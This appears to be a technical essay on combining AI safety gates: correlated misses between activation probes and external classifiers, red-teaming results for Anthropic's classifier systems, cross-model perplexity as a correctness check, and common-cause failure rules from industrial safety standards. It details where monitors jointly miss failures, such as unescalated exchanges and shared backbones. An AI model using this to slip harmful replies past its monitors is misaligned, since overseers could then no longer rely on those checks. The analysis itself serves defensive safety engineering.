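### Blocking when either gate fires

Suppose the programmers' assistant has two harm gates, a probe that misses 8% of the policy's failures and an external monitor that misses 5%. The system blocks a reply if either gate fires, so a failure gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of failures get through. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, the joint-failure identity adds 0.3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.8 percentage points, so about 2.2% get through. Adding the probe to the monitor therefore cuts misses by a factor of 12.5 if the misses are independent, but by a factor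 of only 2.3 if their correlation is 0.3.

The second gate also adds false alarms. Suppose each gate blocks 1% of harmless requests, and their false alarms are as correlated as their misses:

| Rule | Policy failures missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 8% | 1% |
| Monitor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Block if either fires, independent | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Block if either fires, correlation 0.3 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
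| Block only if both fire, independent | 12.6% | 0.01% |
| Block only if both fire, correlation 0.3 | 10.8% | 0.3% |

If a million requests include 100 policy failures, adding the probe at a correlation of 0.3 catches about three more failures and blocks about 6,900 more harmless requests. The operator could instead make the monitor stricter until it blocks 1.7% of harmless requests, as the pair does. If the monitor alone then missed fewer than 2.2% of the failures, the probe would not be worth adding. A fair test therefore compares the pair with each gate alone at the same rate of false alarms.

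### Anthropic's probe and external classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues ran such a test on three gates. One was a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the guarded model. The others were a small external classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small one, fine-tuned from an internal model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. Each gate reads the prompt and the reply while the guarded model is still writing. The researchers set each threshold so that the gate refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

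The probe needed a special training loss because each label covers a whole exchange, while the gate has to score every token. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. The researchers average the probe's logits over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged logit at that position. If a harmful exchange has averages of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, equal weights give a loss of 2.7, nearly all of it from the harmless beginning. With the exponential weights, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss is 0.06. The probe did best with both the averaging and the weighting.

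The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers used none of these red-teamers' exchanges for training. An attack counted as successful if an automated grader judged the reply harmful and the gate never flagged it, so the success rate is a joint failure rate. For the probe, it was about 1.4%. The conditional miss rate also depends on how many of the replies were harmful. If a fifth were, the probe would have missed about 7% of them.

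The probe beat the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers also combined pairs of gates by taking a weighted average of their logits. Pairing the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though it used more compute.

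### What the correlation between the gates shows

Cunningham and colleagues say the probe helped because its scores were less correlated with the small classifier's scores than the extra-small classifier's were. Noise is unlikely to explain the lower correlation, because the probe was more accurate than the extra-small classifier. They conclude that the probe uses signals the external classifiers don't.

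The source of those signals is less clear, because the probe has a different backbone from the external classifiers, uses a linear readout instead of fine-tuned layers, and was trained on a quarter as much data, labelled by another classifier. Researchers could separate these causes by putting a probe on Haiku's activations, or by measuring the correlation with the classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 that labelled the probe's training data. All the models also came from Anthropic, so the comparison can't show whether another developer's model would have added more than the probe did.

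The correlation compares the gates only with each other, not with the policy, so even independent gates can both miss many of the policy's failures. Suppose two gates each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and both miss 10 of the same requests, as independence predicts. The policy complies with 20 of the 1,000. If those 20 include the 10 that both gates miss, half of the policy's failures get through, even though only 1% of harmful requests get past both gates.

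The combined success rate is better evidence because it counts only harmful replies. However, the researchers chose the mixing weight for each pair of gates on the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. This probably explains little of the probe's advantage, because equal weights worked almost as well. A more serious problem is that the test set may not contain failures of Claude Sonnet 4, the model the probe read. The paper's earlier red-teaming campaigns targeted Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. If the exchanges came from those campaigns, they don't show how often the probe misses Sonnet 4's failures.

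### The production system

Anthropic red-teamed four complete systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
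| One classifier for the whole exchange | Opus 4 | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller external classifier first, then a larger one | Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and external classifier together | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last row shows the production system. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

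The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the production system were as vulnerable as the one in the third row, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding at most one would be 48%, or 12% at the first system's rate. The guarded models also differed, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. Experts working outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked across the questions on the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

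The evidence on compute and refusals is much stronger. Replacing the first external classifier with a probe, along with the other changes, cut compute by a factor of eight with no visible loss of robustness. The production system refused about 14 more requests per 100,000 than the third system.

Most of the saving comes from running the external classifier only on exchanges the probe escalates, so the classifier can't catch a failure that the probe scores low. Suppose the probe fails to escalate 2% of the policy's failures, and the classifier misses 3% of those it receives. The system then misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%, and would still miss 2% with a perfect classifier. If the policy's middle layers represent a harmful request as harmless, the probe may not escalate it to the classifier, which is the only gate with a different backbone.

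Lowering the escalation threshold would help, but it would use more compute. An operator could also send the external classifier a random sample of the traffic that the probe doesn't escalate. Sampling 1% would block few additional failures, but it would help the operator estimate how many the probe lets through.

### A second model that reads the answer

A separate model can also serve as a correctness gate. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to do this, in which the second model reads the policy's answer but writes nothing. The main score is cross-model perplexity:

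CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_v(t))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_v(t) is the probability the second model gives to token t, given the question and the earlier tokens. A one-token answer scores 1.1 if the second model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 50 if the probability is 0.02. The score of 50 suggests an error. The same pass also gives cross-model entropy, which measures how evenly the second model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at each position, regardless of which one the policy chose.

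They tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones, measured by AUROC:

| Policy → second model | Task | Policy's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B → Qwen-7B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.503 | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| OLMo-7B → Qwen-7B | Trivia with a source text | 0.636 | 0.466 | 0.843 |
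| Mistral-7B → Qwen-7B | Trivia with a source text | 0.847 | 0.421 | 0.766 |
| Average of 15 pairs | Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| Average of 14 pairs | Trivia with a source text | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| Average of 15 pairs | Trivia without a source text | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| Average of 15 pairs | School mathematics | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On exam questions, OLMo's own entropy was useless for finding its errors, while Qwen's perplexity caught most of them. On trivia with a source text, Qwen's perplexity did worse than chance at finding Mistral's errors, although Mistral's own entropy worked well. Qwen and Mistral were about equally accurate on this task, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they share gaps in knowledge.

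The choice of score seems to be at least part of the problem. Qwen's entropy, from the same pass over the same answers, reached 0.766. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers was 0.301, even worse than Qwen's perplexity. Gorbett and Jana note that perplexity can penalise a correct answer for unexpected wording. An operator who tried only perplexity might wrongly conclude that Qwen couldn't detect Mistral's errors.

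They also conclude that, on exam questions, how much a checker differs from the policy matters more than how much more accurate it is. The perplexity results were unrelated to the accuracy gap between the two models, and the best result came from a pair of similar size but different families. However, their full results include seven cases in which a small model was checked by both a larger model from its own family and a larger one from another family. The same-family checker's perplexity did better in all seven, once by only 0.001, even though that checker was the less accurate of the two in three cases. Related models may word their answers more similarly, which would make perplexity a cleaner signal. Cross-family checking did better in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but those checkers gave explicit verdicts.

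Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two final answers can work much better than using perplexity. On school mathematics, comparing answers gave an average AUROC of 0.898, against 0.623 for perplexity. On exam questions, the two methods were about equal, at 0.756 and 0.749 for model pairs with an accuracy gap above five points. Writing a full solution takes far more compute than reading one.

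In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the policy. On the mathematics problems, for example, Qwen-7B was right 90% of the time and the smallest Llama 37%. An operator who could run Qwen on every problem would do better to use its answers directly. External monitors are usually smaller and weaker than the policy, and Gorbett and Jana didn't test that arrangement. The models they tested are also much weaker than current ones, whose errors may overlap more.

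### How safety engineers treat a shared component

Engineers in other industries have long had to judge how much protection two devices provide when they share something. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why one device failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. When a probe and its policy both misread a request, the misleading request is the root cause and the shared backbone is the coupling factor. Rausand also lists other coupling factors, such as shared design, software, staff, procedures and environment.

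The most common way to quantify this is the beta-factor model. It divides a device's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to common causes, λ_c, and defines β = λ_c/λ. If two identical devices each fail with a small probability p, then

P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both devices fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. If the devices were independent, it would be 0.0001. Adding a third device of the same kind would reduce the probability that all fail only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, because all three still fail whenever the common cause occurs. For small p, β is almost equal to the correlation r in the joint-failure identity.

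The model assumes that a common cause disables every device at once. It also assumes that the devices are identical, so it fits two similar gates better than a policy and its gate.

Engineers often take β from a checklist. Rausand describes one from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has about 40 questions and gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. β may be higher in real equipment. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommend values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook.

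IEC (2010) limits the checklist method to hardware-related common causes, so its β values can't be applied to neural networks. An AI developer has to estimate β from failures instead. β is roughly 0.45 for the two Claude judges in Yang's study.

The standard also has rules about when engineers may multiply failure probabilities. In a draft of its first part, IEC (1997) requires systems that count as independent to:

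- use entirely different approaches to reach the same result;
- use different types of equipment;
- share no parts or services whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously;
- share no operating, maintenance or test procedures;
- be physically separated, so that foreseeable failures don't spread.

Systems that don't meet all five conditions may still count as independent if an analysis shows that dependent failures are rare enough for the required level of safety. A probe on the policy clearly breaks the third condition. An external classifier fine-tuned from a sibling model has separate weights, but it uses the same type of technology and probably the same test procedures, so it would need the analysis too. The two models can also share software outside them. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through however good the classifiers were.

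Under another rule in the draft, parts shared by safety functions with different requirements must meet the strictest requirement unless engineers can show sufficient independence. If this rule were applied to a probe, the whole shared backbone would have to meet the gate's standard, even though the probe itself may be tiny.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, takes a similar approach. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. According to Microchip's *Rationale*, engineers can split a D requirement between two elements that each meet B. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both elements keep the original grade unless they are sufficiently independent. Embitel's *How Important Is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* points out that preventing one element's failure from spreading to the other doesn't cover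 common causes. Similarly, blocking the gate's gradient at the branch keeps the gate's training from damaging the policy, but both can still misread the same input.

Chemical plants have a stricter rule for control systems, which play much the same role as the policy. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes a method in which a control system gets no credit as protection against an event it caused. For other events, engineers may assume that it reduces the risk at most tenfold. By the same logic, a model's check of its own answer would get no credit. That seems too strict for probes, which catch many failures that arise after the branch, but it is a sensible starting point until an operator has measured the conditional miss rate.

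The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes plant designs that range from fully separate control and safety systems to both running on the same logic unit. It says the shared design can have advantages but may need significant extra technical and organisational measures. One reason it gives for separation is that control systems change far more often than safety systems, and separation lets engineers change one without affecting the other. The same reason applies to models that are fine-tuned frequently.

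### What each design stops sharing

Developers can reduce sharing in several ways, each of which removes a different source of joint failure:

| Design | What it no longer shares with the policy | Errors the two may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another head on the policy's activations | The final readout | Any error in the shared layers | Almost no compute |
| Branch with its own later layers | The layers after the branch | Errors that arise before the branch | A few layers of extra compute |
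| Frozen copy of the old backbone | Changes from later training | Errors the backbone already had | Another pass through the copied layers |
| Same model with a narrower question | The task and many activations | False claims stored in the weights | Extra model calls |
| Sibling model | The weights | Errors from common training data | A second model, usually smaller |
| Another developer's model | The weights and much of the training process | Errors from public data, and inputs that are hard for any model | A second model and an outside supplier |
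| Monitor with other evidence, such as test results or another sensor | Some of the information | Mistakes in interpreting the evidence | Collecting the evidence |

The designs lower in the table aren't always better. Another head is enough for errors that arise after the branch, and a weaker external model may miss more of them. When the guarded model invents functions for an unfamiliar library, running the code would help more than adding another model.

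A separate gate with a fifth of the policy's compute may be more independent than a probe but miss more failures overall. Philip Koopman, an engineer quoted in Analog Devices' *Is Implementing Diverse Software Worth the Effort?*, makes a similar point about ordinary software. He thinks a team with limited resources is better off making one very good version than two weaker ones, because the two will probably share many bugs.

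An operator can choose between the designs by collecting policy failures that the current gate missed and testing each candidate on them, with thresholds set so that every candidate adds the same number of false alarms. A candidate that catches few of these failures adds little protection, however different its weights are. If a head that takes little compute catches most of them, a second model may be unnecessary.
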